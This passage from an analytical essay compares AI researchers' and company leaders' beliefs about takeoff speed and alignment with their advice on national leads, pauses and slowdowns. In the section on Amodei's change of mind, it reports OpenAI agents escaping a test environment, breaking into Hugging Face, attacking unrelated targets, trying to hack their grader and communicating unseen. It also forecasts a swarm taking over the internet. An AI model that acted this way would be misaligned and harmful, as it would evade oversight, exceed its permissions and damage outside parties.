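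He also worried about who would comply with a pause. If only the companies most concerned about extinction paused, the least concerned would gain influence. If the United States paused its largest training runs while other countries kept building chip factories and data centres, the international race would become closer, leaving less room for safety.

Shulman's first choice was an international deal to regulate the pace of progress during the most dangerous period. Failing that, he wanted a race between large international blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. He thought the worst outcome might be a very close race between companies.

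Shulman believes that takeoff will be fast and that extra months would help with alignment. People with those beliefs have the strongest reason to want a lead that leaves time for safety work. Shulman argued in 2011, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, that a leader could use its advantage to go slowly, so neither company's commercial interests can explain why he first found the argument convincing.

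Whether the argument is right depends on what happens when the leader stops. A rival country might gain a large enough lead to be careful. It might feel less pressure to hurry, and pause as well. It might also have to slow down, because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman has granted that the copying effect is real, but he expects the gap to close anyway.

### An agreement first

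The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum asked whether racing is in a country's self-interest, starting from the premise, shared by supporters of racing, that AI could soon bring its owner world domination. They change two payoffs in the supporters' prisoner's dilemma but keep the payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint and 0 for holding back alone.

The researchers cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, and solving alignment would remove only one of them. A perfectly obedient AI could still help its owner seize power, and a country afraid of falling behind might start a war to avoid it. Legislatures and diplomats cannot just work faster to keep up. Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. A test for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when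 a model fails. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as much time with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

They then cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because domination may be hard to achieve. A country might have to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres long before that. An intelligence explosion might produce a large enough gap, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the result.

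Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that, with their revised numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back. Both give 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Their case also depends on the claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race.

We can work out how large that effect has to be. Suppose the rival holds back with probability *r* if you race and *q* if you don't. Racing is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, and holding back is worth 3*q*. If *r* is 10%, holding back is better only if *q* is above 40%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a substantial effect, because racing convinces a rival that it has to race too, and because a country that holds back can still use threats or offer a deal with inspections. They thought in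 2025 that no real race to human-level AI had begun. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the *AI 2040* scenario, has a plan for that situation. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the end of 2028 as his median forecast for the full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to Rodriguez's interview with him. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

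That December, Lifland (2026) gave the project's position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, he argued, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

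This is close to the advice for the middle row of Grace's game. A lead still matters to Lifland because the United States would need one if the talks failed, but the project doesn't want to keep it once there is a deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the frontier, because he thinks a monopoly on AI would be terrible. Someone whose real aim was American dominance would be unlikely to propose that.

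The proposed slowdown lasts about a decade, although the project is not sure that is enough. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives the reasons for not going slower. Governments might abandon the deal, as they have abandoned arms control treaties. The project estimates that each side could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret programme using them would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of small laboratories.

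People who think alignment is even harder want a longer halt. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic suggested that we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use a longer halt to raise human intelligence. One of the scenario's authors agreed that an indefinite halt was a serious proposal and might be better than their own plan.

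By July 2026 Kokotajlo had also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Shulman had accepted part of this but still expected China to close the gap. Their disagreement about an American pause is therefore partly a factual one about how much of China's progress comes from copying.

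### Funders and friends

Some of the best-known advocates of a lead who worked outside the AI companies had close ties to them. In 2023, when Holden Karnofsky listed successful but careful AI projects among the ways to reduce risk, he had no job at an AI company. But his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. He had also sat on OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy gave the company a $30 million grant, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his argument for an American lead in 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, and that year he founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. He may have invested because he believed his own forecasts, but neither man is evidence of what people without a stake think.

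The rest of the group has weaker ties. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Christiano was working there when he wrote about takeoff. Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy, which also funded MIRI and AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given money to MIRI for many years, were both early investors in Anthropic. MIRI still demanded a halt that would close Anthropic's main business, so these donors were probably not paying for favourable opinions. But donors can influence which questions researchers ask without telling them what to conclude.

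Friendship may have influenced researchers more than money did. Grace described a near-taboo on discussing an AI slowdown before 2022. One reason people gave was that doing so would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill safety researchers thought they needed. She also suspected that some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying, while others disliked sounding like enemies of technology or found the work fascinating. Researchers with no salary from an AI company can therefore still rationalize building AI, and their years of silence about slowing down are weak evidence that they had considered the idea and rejected it.

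Warnings from MIRI and the AI Futures Project also suit those groups' interests, though these differ from the interests of a company that wants to keep building. MIRI would find it awkward to tell donors who fear extinction that alignment had turned out to be easy. The AI Futures Project became famous by predicting that AI would advance very quickly, so its reputation would suffer if progress stalled.

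### What an outsider can sincerely support

Shulman knows the arguments well, takes the danger of extinction seriously, has no company to promote, and still wants a lead, so critics are wrong to say that nobody who believed in the danger could accept a race. But he supports a lead only as a second choice, and only if the leader is far enough ahead to slow down and actually does so. Greenblatt also expects more safety from an international agreement than from any company's lead. A company that cited their reasoning while opposing an agreement, or while running level with its competitors, would be adopting their conclusion without meeting its conditions.

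We should not read much into how many of these researchers hold each view, because agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. They are a small group who have worked together and argued with each other for years. Shulman used to work at MIRI, AI Impacts began as a MIRI project, and Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI. They started from a shared concern about superintelligence, which most economists and security experts did not have.

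Their disagreements are more informative, because they mostly match differences in stated beliefs. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he might think differently about a pause if all the great powers backed a binding agreement. Lifland would stop supporting a pause if China proved determined to race. Each has named an event that outsiders could observe and that would move him towards the other's position.

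## What OpenAI and Anthropic said about speed, difficulty and the lead

Unlike Shulman and Lifland, OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI, but their leaders have also for years published their views on takeoff, alignment and who should be ahead. Because these documents are dated, we can check whether the companies' advice changed after their beliefs did, and whether the new advice fits the new beliefs.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

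When OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, it was a nonprofit funded by donations, with nothing to sell. It wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to benefit everybody. It feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

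A project's lead can grow without anyone speeding up if its closest rival drops out. Suppose one project is two months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everybody else. If OpenAI joins it, the lead grows from two months to twelve. In 2018, then, OpenAI wanted some careful project to be comfortably ahead but did not insist on being that project. It did think it had to stay at the cutting edge of research, because it expected advocacy alone to achieve too little.

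OpenAI's promise leaves OpenAI to decide which rivals are careful and share its values. It also covers only a rival that gets close to success before OpenAI does, and in a tight race two companies may each have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is therefore weakest in the kind of race that worried OpenAI most.

By 2026 Anthropic had arguably come close enough. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the trend of the past decade lasted another year or two, it would probably produce what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. When Amodei called that month for the whole industry to slow down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably,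 which is a much smaller concession than leaving the race to help Anthropic.

### Starting early to avoid a sudden jump

Altman's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* sorted possible futures by whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the takeoff after it would be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. He added that an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less spare computing power for AI to expand into.

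To see why, suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, and developers always train their largest models on all the chips they can get. Their models then improve about as fast as factories make chips. If the developers stop for three years while the factories keep going, the next training run can use eight times as many chips as the last one. Systems that would have arrived over three years would instead arrive within a few months. The extra chips could also run many more copies of the first AI able to do AI research, so those copies would develop better successors faster.

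Altman made this safety argument for going faster three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Microsoft had just agreed to invest billions of dollars in the company. It is still a serious argument, and it does not depend on OpenAI being the one to start early. Its main weakness is the assumption that factories would have made the chips anyway. Nvidia, which designs most of them, sold $15 billion worth of data-centre products in the year to January 2023 and $115 billion worth two years later, largely because ChatGPT's success had persuaded other companies to build AI too. If AI products create the demand for chips, starting early causes much of the chip production that the argument assumes would have happened anyway.

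The rest of the essay was more cautious than its critics usually acknowledge. Altman wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential, and that stronger models would need new alignment techniques. He expected progress to be quick in the final stages even if it began slowly. He thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. At some point, they might also have to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for training.

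### More chips, and a faster takeoff

A year later, in February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion for chip factories and the power to run them, a figure he later disputed. He said publicly that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than anyone planned to build, because they were crucial to economic competitiveness. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years and secure American leadership in AI.

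This does not flatly contradict the 2023 essay. Spare computing power means chips that nobody is using for AI, and OpenAI meant to use its chips as soon as it got them. But Altman had counted on a chip shortage to keep the takeoff slow, and he was now working to end that shortage. He had also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of their computing power. A new belief could have justified the change, for instance that alignment was easier than he had thought or that takeoff would be slow however many chips there were, but the reasons he gave were about competition.

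On 31 January 2025, ten days after the Stargate announcement, Altman told Reddit users that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. Someone who held the views in the 2023 essay should have become warier of adding computing power after coming to expect a faster takeoff, but OpenAI's building plans kept growing. Altman's new belief was inconvenient for those plans, so this isn't rationalization of the kind Cushman describes. It suggests that his view of takeoff had little influence on how much computing power OpenAI wanted.

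Five weeks later, in March 2025, OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety. It had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasoned that if progress comes in a leap, developers should practice by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If progress is gradual, they can learn by releasing each system and watching what happens. This did not contradict Altman, because a fast takeoff could still follow a gradual path to AGI. But OpenAI acted on the belief in gradual progress, which was the only one of the two that supported its habit of releasing new products quickly.

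In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that the world would experience it as a smooth curve. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He did not argue for keeping a lead in the essay, although OpenAI had told the White House in March that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. In November 2025 OpenAI said the whole field might need to slow down as it approached AI that could improve itself.

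### OpenAI's proposal for limits

By September 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

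Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

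The proposal is less of a reversal than it looks, because OpenAI had been saying since 2023 that developers should slow down together at some critical point. For more than three years, however, it did not say which point. This table lists OpenAI's main statements alongside its commercial position at the time.

| Date | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Advice about the lead | Commercial position |
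| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | No forecast | Precautions will take time | Stay at the cutting edge, but help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first | Nonprofit with no products |
| February 2023 | Could be slow or fast; an early start makes slow more likely | Possibly existential risk; new techniques needed | Start early, release gradually, slow down together at critical moments | ChatGPT three months old; Microsoft investing billions |
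| February 2024 | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason | Build far more chip factories and data centres | Sales reportedly running at $2 billion a year |
| January 2025 | Fast takeoff more plausible than before | Little said | Secure American leadership through Stargate | Reported loss of about $5 billion in 2024 |
| June 2025 | Has started, and will feel smooth | Must be solved before superintelligence spreads | Avoid concentrating superintelligence in any one place | Sales running at about $10 billion a year |
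| November 2025 | AI may come to improve itself | Potentially catastrophic | The whole field may need to slow down | About $1.4 trillion in planned spending on computing over eight years |
| September 2026 | AI now works as a research intern | Not solved well enough for full speed to continue for long | Do not race at all costs | New flagship model released days earlier |
| November 2026 | Capability limits needed | Human control matters more than building superintelligence | Shared limits for all leading developers | Planning to sell shares to the public |

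Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's stated view of takeoff became more worrying, while its expansion plans grew much larger. Belief and advice match most clearly in the last two rows, after AI had begun to automate some of OpenAI's research.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 the company set out its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It described three possibilities for how hard alignment is, without claiming to know which was true. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, and nobody should build one.

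Anthropic said what it would do depending on how difficult alignment proved to be. If alignment was easy, it would help spread the benefits of AI and prevent misuse. In an intermediate case, it would look for the problems and develop solutions. If alignment was impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. This nearly meets the test of saying in advance what would change your course, though Anthropic didn't say how much evidence would move it from one scenario to the next.

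Anthropic also said it trained powerful models because it expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems could not study them. This argument is about access to models, not about keeping China behind, and strictly speaking it requires only that Anthropic stay near the front. Lawfare describes a second part of the company's reasoning, that careful laboratories should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. Lawfare also advises policymakers to be somewhat sceptical of Amodei because he has a large financial stake in the company.

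### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

From 2024, Amodei wrote more about countries than companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. He expected it to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but no less, because experiments on living things take time. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, scaling quickly and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining.

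The essay's case for a lead was mostly that the leader's values shape the outcome. The essay left most of the risks aside, so the case did not depend on alignment being hard.

In January 2025 a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the American technology industry. Amodei responded that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. He argued that China could not keep up in 2026 and 2027 without millions of advanced chips, and that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one because AI would eventually help to build smarter AI. This is sound reasoning for someone who expects recursive self-improvement, but it is also what a company would want to say about a new competitor.

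In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei added the claim that a lead could provide time for safety research. He feared that research on reading what happens inside a neural network would not be ready before powerful AI arrived. He thought export controls could give democracies a lead of one to two years, and that they could use part of it to make this research work before they built truly powerful systems. He wrote this seventeen months before he asked the industry to slow down.

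In January 2026 Amodei estimated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without help. He called a substantial slowdown untenable, because autocracies would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. But he thought a slight slowdown was possible if the United States denied its rivals chips for a few years, giving it a buffer to build AI more carefully. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, called the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work.

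Anthropic used the same reasoning with the government. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the United States was at least several months ahead, and that Chinese companies stayed that close by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training on the outputs of American models. It called 2026 a probable "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones, but he still wanted democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because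 Chinese rivals were closing the gap.

| Date | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Advice about the lead | Commercial position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Huge effects perhaps within a decade | Unknown, from easy to impossible | Stay near the frontier to study the newest models | First public sale of Claude days away |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI possible from 2026; physical experiments limit its effects | Mostly left aside | Democracies should gain a clear advantage, partly by scaling quickly | $4 billion invested by Amazon |
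| January 2025 | Powerful AI likely in 2026–27; self-improvement could make a lead last | Little said | Deny China millions of chips | Sales running at about $1 billion a year; DeepSeek a new rival |
| April 2025 | Powerful AI possible in 2026–27 | Research may not be ready in time | Gain one to two years and spend part of it | Sales running at about $2 billion a year |
| January 2026 | AI may build its successors in 1–2 years | Serious but manageable | Use chip controls to buy time for a slight slowdown | Sales running at about $9 billion a year |
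| May 2026 | AI increasingly helps to build AI | No estimate | Lock in 12 to 24 months over China | Weeks from filing to sell shares |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI likely in a year or two | Loss of control may soon be a serious risk | Binding tests at home; deny chips to adversaries | Draft filing made; new model on sale |
| September 2026 | Much faster since the summer | An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Slow down by no more than the lead, and enlarge the lead | Ahead of OpenAI, with two profitable quarters |
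| November 2026 | Everything happening faster | Solvable; Anthropic would stop if it thought otherwise | Legal speed limits, but do not let autocracies be first | Preparing to sell shares |

Amodei's forecasts barely moved while Anthropic's sales grew ninefold. In February 2025 Anthropic said powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. In June 2026 Amodei thought it was a year or two away. This counts against the suspicion that he adjusted his beliefs to suit each stage of the business. It also means that a changed forecast cannot explain why he changed his advice in September 2026.

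### Amodei's defence of his change of mind

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democracies to coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, with government support, and wanted democratic governments to seek whatever agreement they could with authoritarian ones.

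Amodei wrote that a pause like the one proposed in the open letter of March 2023 made little sense then, because nobody knew how to use the time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models do show what can go wrong, so an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities would be far more useful.

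Anthropic had made the same argument at the time. *Core Views*, published two weeks before the open letter, said that the worst problems might show up only in much stronger systems. Shulman, who had no AI company to protect, also thought 2023 was the wrong year for a pause. So Amodei did not invent this reason afterwards to excuse racing.

He probably overstated it. An extra year in 2023 would have been less useful than an extra year now, but it would still have been of some use. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the company still trains Claude with a constitution. Much of Anthropic's early research on interpreting neural networks used very small models.

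Amodei also thinks that slowing down gives the public time to decide how to use the technology. That benefit did not depend on how capable the models were. In June he had complained that governments' first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. He argued that in 2023, rules written before anyone knew what form the dangers would take could have wasted effort on the wrong dangers. That is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but a weaker reason to build at full speed in the meantime.

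### The two things that changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his advice. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was what OpenAI's agents had done.

During a cybersecurity test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the system that was grading them. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that it discovered this only after the break-in. Axios reported that OpenAI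 then paused parts of its development of new models.

The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a swarm with the same aims and more ability could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026), who is sceptical of the slowdown, recommends writing this forecast down because it can be checked. The period runs from March to September 2027. But the forecast will be hard to score if companies do slow down and nothing happens.

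The incident is better evidence than the acceleration for a change of mind, because Amodei had expected the acceleration. In January he had estimated that fully automated AI development was one or two years away, and in May Anthropic had described AI's growing role in building AI as a reason to tighten export controls quickly. Seeing the acceleration happen is more convincing than predicting it, but it should not overturn the plans of someone who was already fairly sure it was coming.

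The incident made the optimistic scenario in *Core Views* much less likely, because the latest methods at one of the richest AI companies had produced agents with aims that nobody intended, and the company had missed the signs for months. It was weaker evidence about which of the other two scenarios was true, because the same failure could happen whether a year or two of work would solve the problem or nothing would. Amodei concluded that extra time would help, which is true only in the intermediate scenario.

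He left out other things that had changed by September. Employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had made their appeal for pacing in July. Shultz (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that the essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic had also moved ahead of OpenAI, and the company in front may lose least when everyone slows down. Any of these could have affected the timing. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called slowing down the companies' "enlightened self-interest". On this view, the companies could act on both their interests and the evidence.

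### What changed and what did not

Amodei's advice about pace changed. In October 2024 he wanted democracies to scale quickly, in January 2026 he could imagine a slight slowdown, and in September he wanted American companies to slow down by as much as their lead over China allowed. Throughout, he aimed to keep democracies ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request in the September essay that Washington not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

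Someone who comes to expect somewhat harder alignment and a faster takeoff has, if anything, more reason to want a lead, though critics treat Amodei's unchanged aim of staying ahead as a sign that his reasons don't matter to him. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would neglect alignment, and that even if they avoided disaster they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The military concern would hold almost regardless of what researchers discovered about alignment.

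Amodei's unchanged aim therefore doesn't show whether he is sincere, because he would keep wanting a lead whether he believed all this or only wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. If alignment turned out to be easy and he still cited it as a reason for chip controls, that would be more revealing.

### Whether the May and September papers agree

The two papers use the same numbers. In May Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, and in September Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment. The two goals also fit together, because slowing China is one way for a company to slow down without losing its lead.

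Suppose American companies are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability at their normal speed, and Chinese companies are 6 months behind them. The Chinese companies will get there in month 18, so the Americans can take 18 months instead of 12 and use the extra 6 for safety work. If chip controls cut the Chinese companies' speed by a quarter, they will get there in month 24, and the Americans can gain 12 months. Someone who wants a longer slowdown but won't let China take the lead should want stricter controls, so the May paper might have been preparation for September.

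In the May paper, Anthropic mentioned "breathing room" for democracies to set rules, influence over China, military deterrence and larger markets as benefits of a lead. It also argued that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety measures. It did not say that American companies should use the lead to slow down, although Amodei had said so in April 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic was addressing a government that wanted to win, and it may have picked the reasons that its audience already accepted, as Mills would expect.

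Anthropic wanted a 12 to 24 month lead by 2028, but in September Amodei feared catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. By then, the United States would have only its current lead, which Anthropic put at several months at least. New chip controls would take time to have an effect because Chinese companies keep the chips they already own. The plan would allow an extra year or two of safety work, but probably not until after the period that worries Amodei most.

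Slowing down also uses up a lead. In the example, if the Americans use all 12 months of theirs, they reach the dangerous level at the same time as the Chinese. This is the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic described in May as the bad outcome, and it happens at the worst time. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That is true only if China slows down just as much, either because it agrees to or because it runs short of chips and American models to copy.

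Both papers also assume that the American side is the careful one. Anthropic had some evidence for this in May. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and a DeepSeek model had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in a test of a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for American models. In September Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet he wrote that essay in response to an American company's failure to prevent them, and he admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies had shown that they were better at making models refuse malicious requests, but not that they were better at controlling swarms of agents, which is a different skill.

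Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but imagining it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The criticism is only partly right, because Amodei considers both the case in which China loses control of its AI and the case in which it keeps control. But he pays less attention to the case in which the United States stays ahead and loses control of its own AI. Bauschard also objects that an overwhelming American lead might tempt China to act before it loses the chance.

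The papers also rely on China cooperating with a country that is trying to hold it back. Anthropic argued in May that talks on AI safety go best when the United States is far ahead. Chinese officials reacted to the September essay by accusing the United States of seeking technological hegemony, as Stan reported, and Chinese researchers complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. It proposes threatening further restrictions to get a mutual deal, which makes the lead something to bargain away. But Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiated. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that autumn, so the controls have not prevented all cooperation.

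### The condition for stopping

In November, Amodei (2026) explained more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why Anthropic wants to be ahead of other companies. He said it aimed to set an example that rivals would have to copy, because good researchers prefer to work for responsible companies. He called this a race to the top, and denied that Anthropic was rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. He admitted that setting an example works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

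Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that these admissions weaken the case for the strategy. If Anthropic can raise standards from second place, and taking the lead makes everyone go faster, then leading makes sense only if the standards are high enough to make superintelligence safe, and he thinks they are far too low. Amodei's answer depends on his belief that careful choices can make the risks very small. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was less confident in September. According to Axios, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

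Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Anthropic had described this pessimistic scenario in 2023, but then it promised only to raise the alarm. Amodei gave no test for when the new promise would apply, and only Anthropic can report what it believes. OpenAI's Charter was easier to check because it gave a probability and a number of years, which outsiders could compare with events.

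## Whether anyone gave up part of a lead for safety

Companies' past actions are easier to check than Amodei's promise to stop. A company that accepts the lead-based argument should sometimes let rivals narrow the gap while it does safety work. It can withhold a finished model from customers, keep its own researchers from using the model, or delay training the next one. Withholding a model from customers costs money, but the company can still use it internally to build a successor, so rivals may gain customers without narrowing the technical gap.

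### Finished models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and released it to the public in March 2023. That month, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said it had chosen to use the model for safety research and had begun selling it once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems narrowed. Between those dates, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained about 100 million users in two months.

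The evidence that Anthropic delayed releasing Claude is better than the evidence that it did so for safety. Anthropic published its reason only after ChatGPT had shown how valuable a chatbot could be. In early 2022 it was a year-old research company with little to sell, and few people expected chatbots to become a huge business, so a company that didn't care about safety might have waited too. Anthropic did give up the chance to be first, but nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded as ChatGPT did.

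OpenAI waited as well. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it on the same day as Claude. But during those months it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, and that launch did more than anything else to start the commercial race.

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's executives told their staff that a company with its reputation had to be more careful than a start-up. Competition then weakened that caution, and a month later the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

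The best example of a company giving up part of a lead for safety is Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Amodei's account, reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it shared them only with a few partners that defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

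In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had roughly eight months before a Chinese developer reached a similar level, and for four of those months Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public. If the Chinese developer had been only one month behind, waiting four months would have achieved much less. The lead provided time for safety, as supporters of the time claim say it should, although that time went into preventing misuse, not alignment.

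Anthropic lost sales because of the delay, but it may not have lost much of its technical lead. Nothing in Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic's own researchers stopped using the models. Keeping a model private also stops rivals from training on its outputs, which Anthropic says is one way Chinese companies keep up.

### Contracts, share sales and outside inspectors

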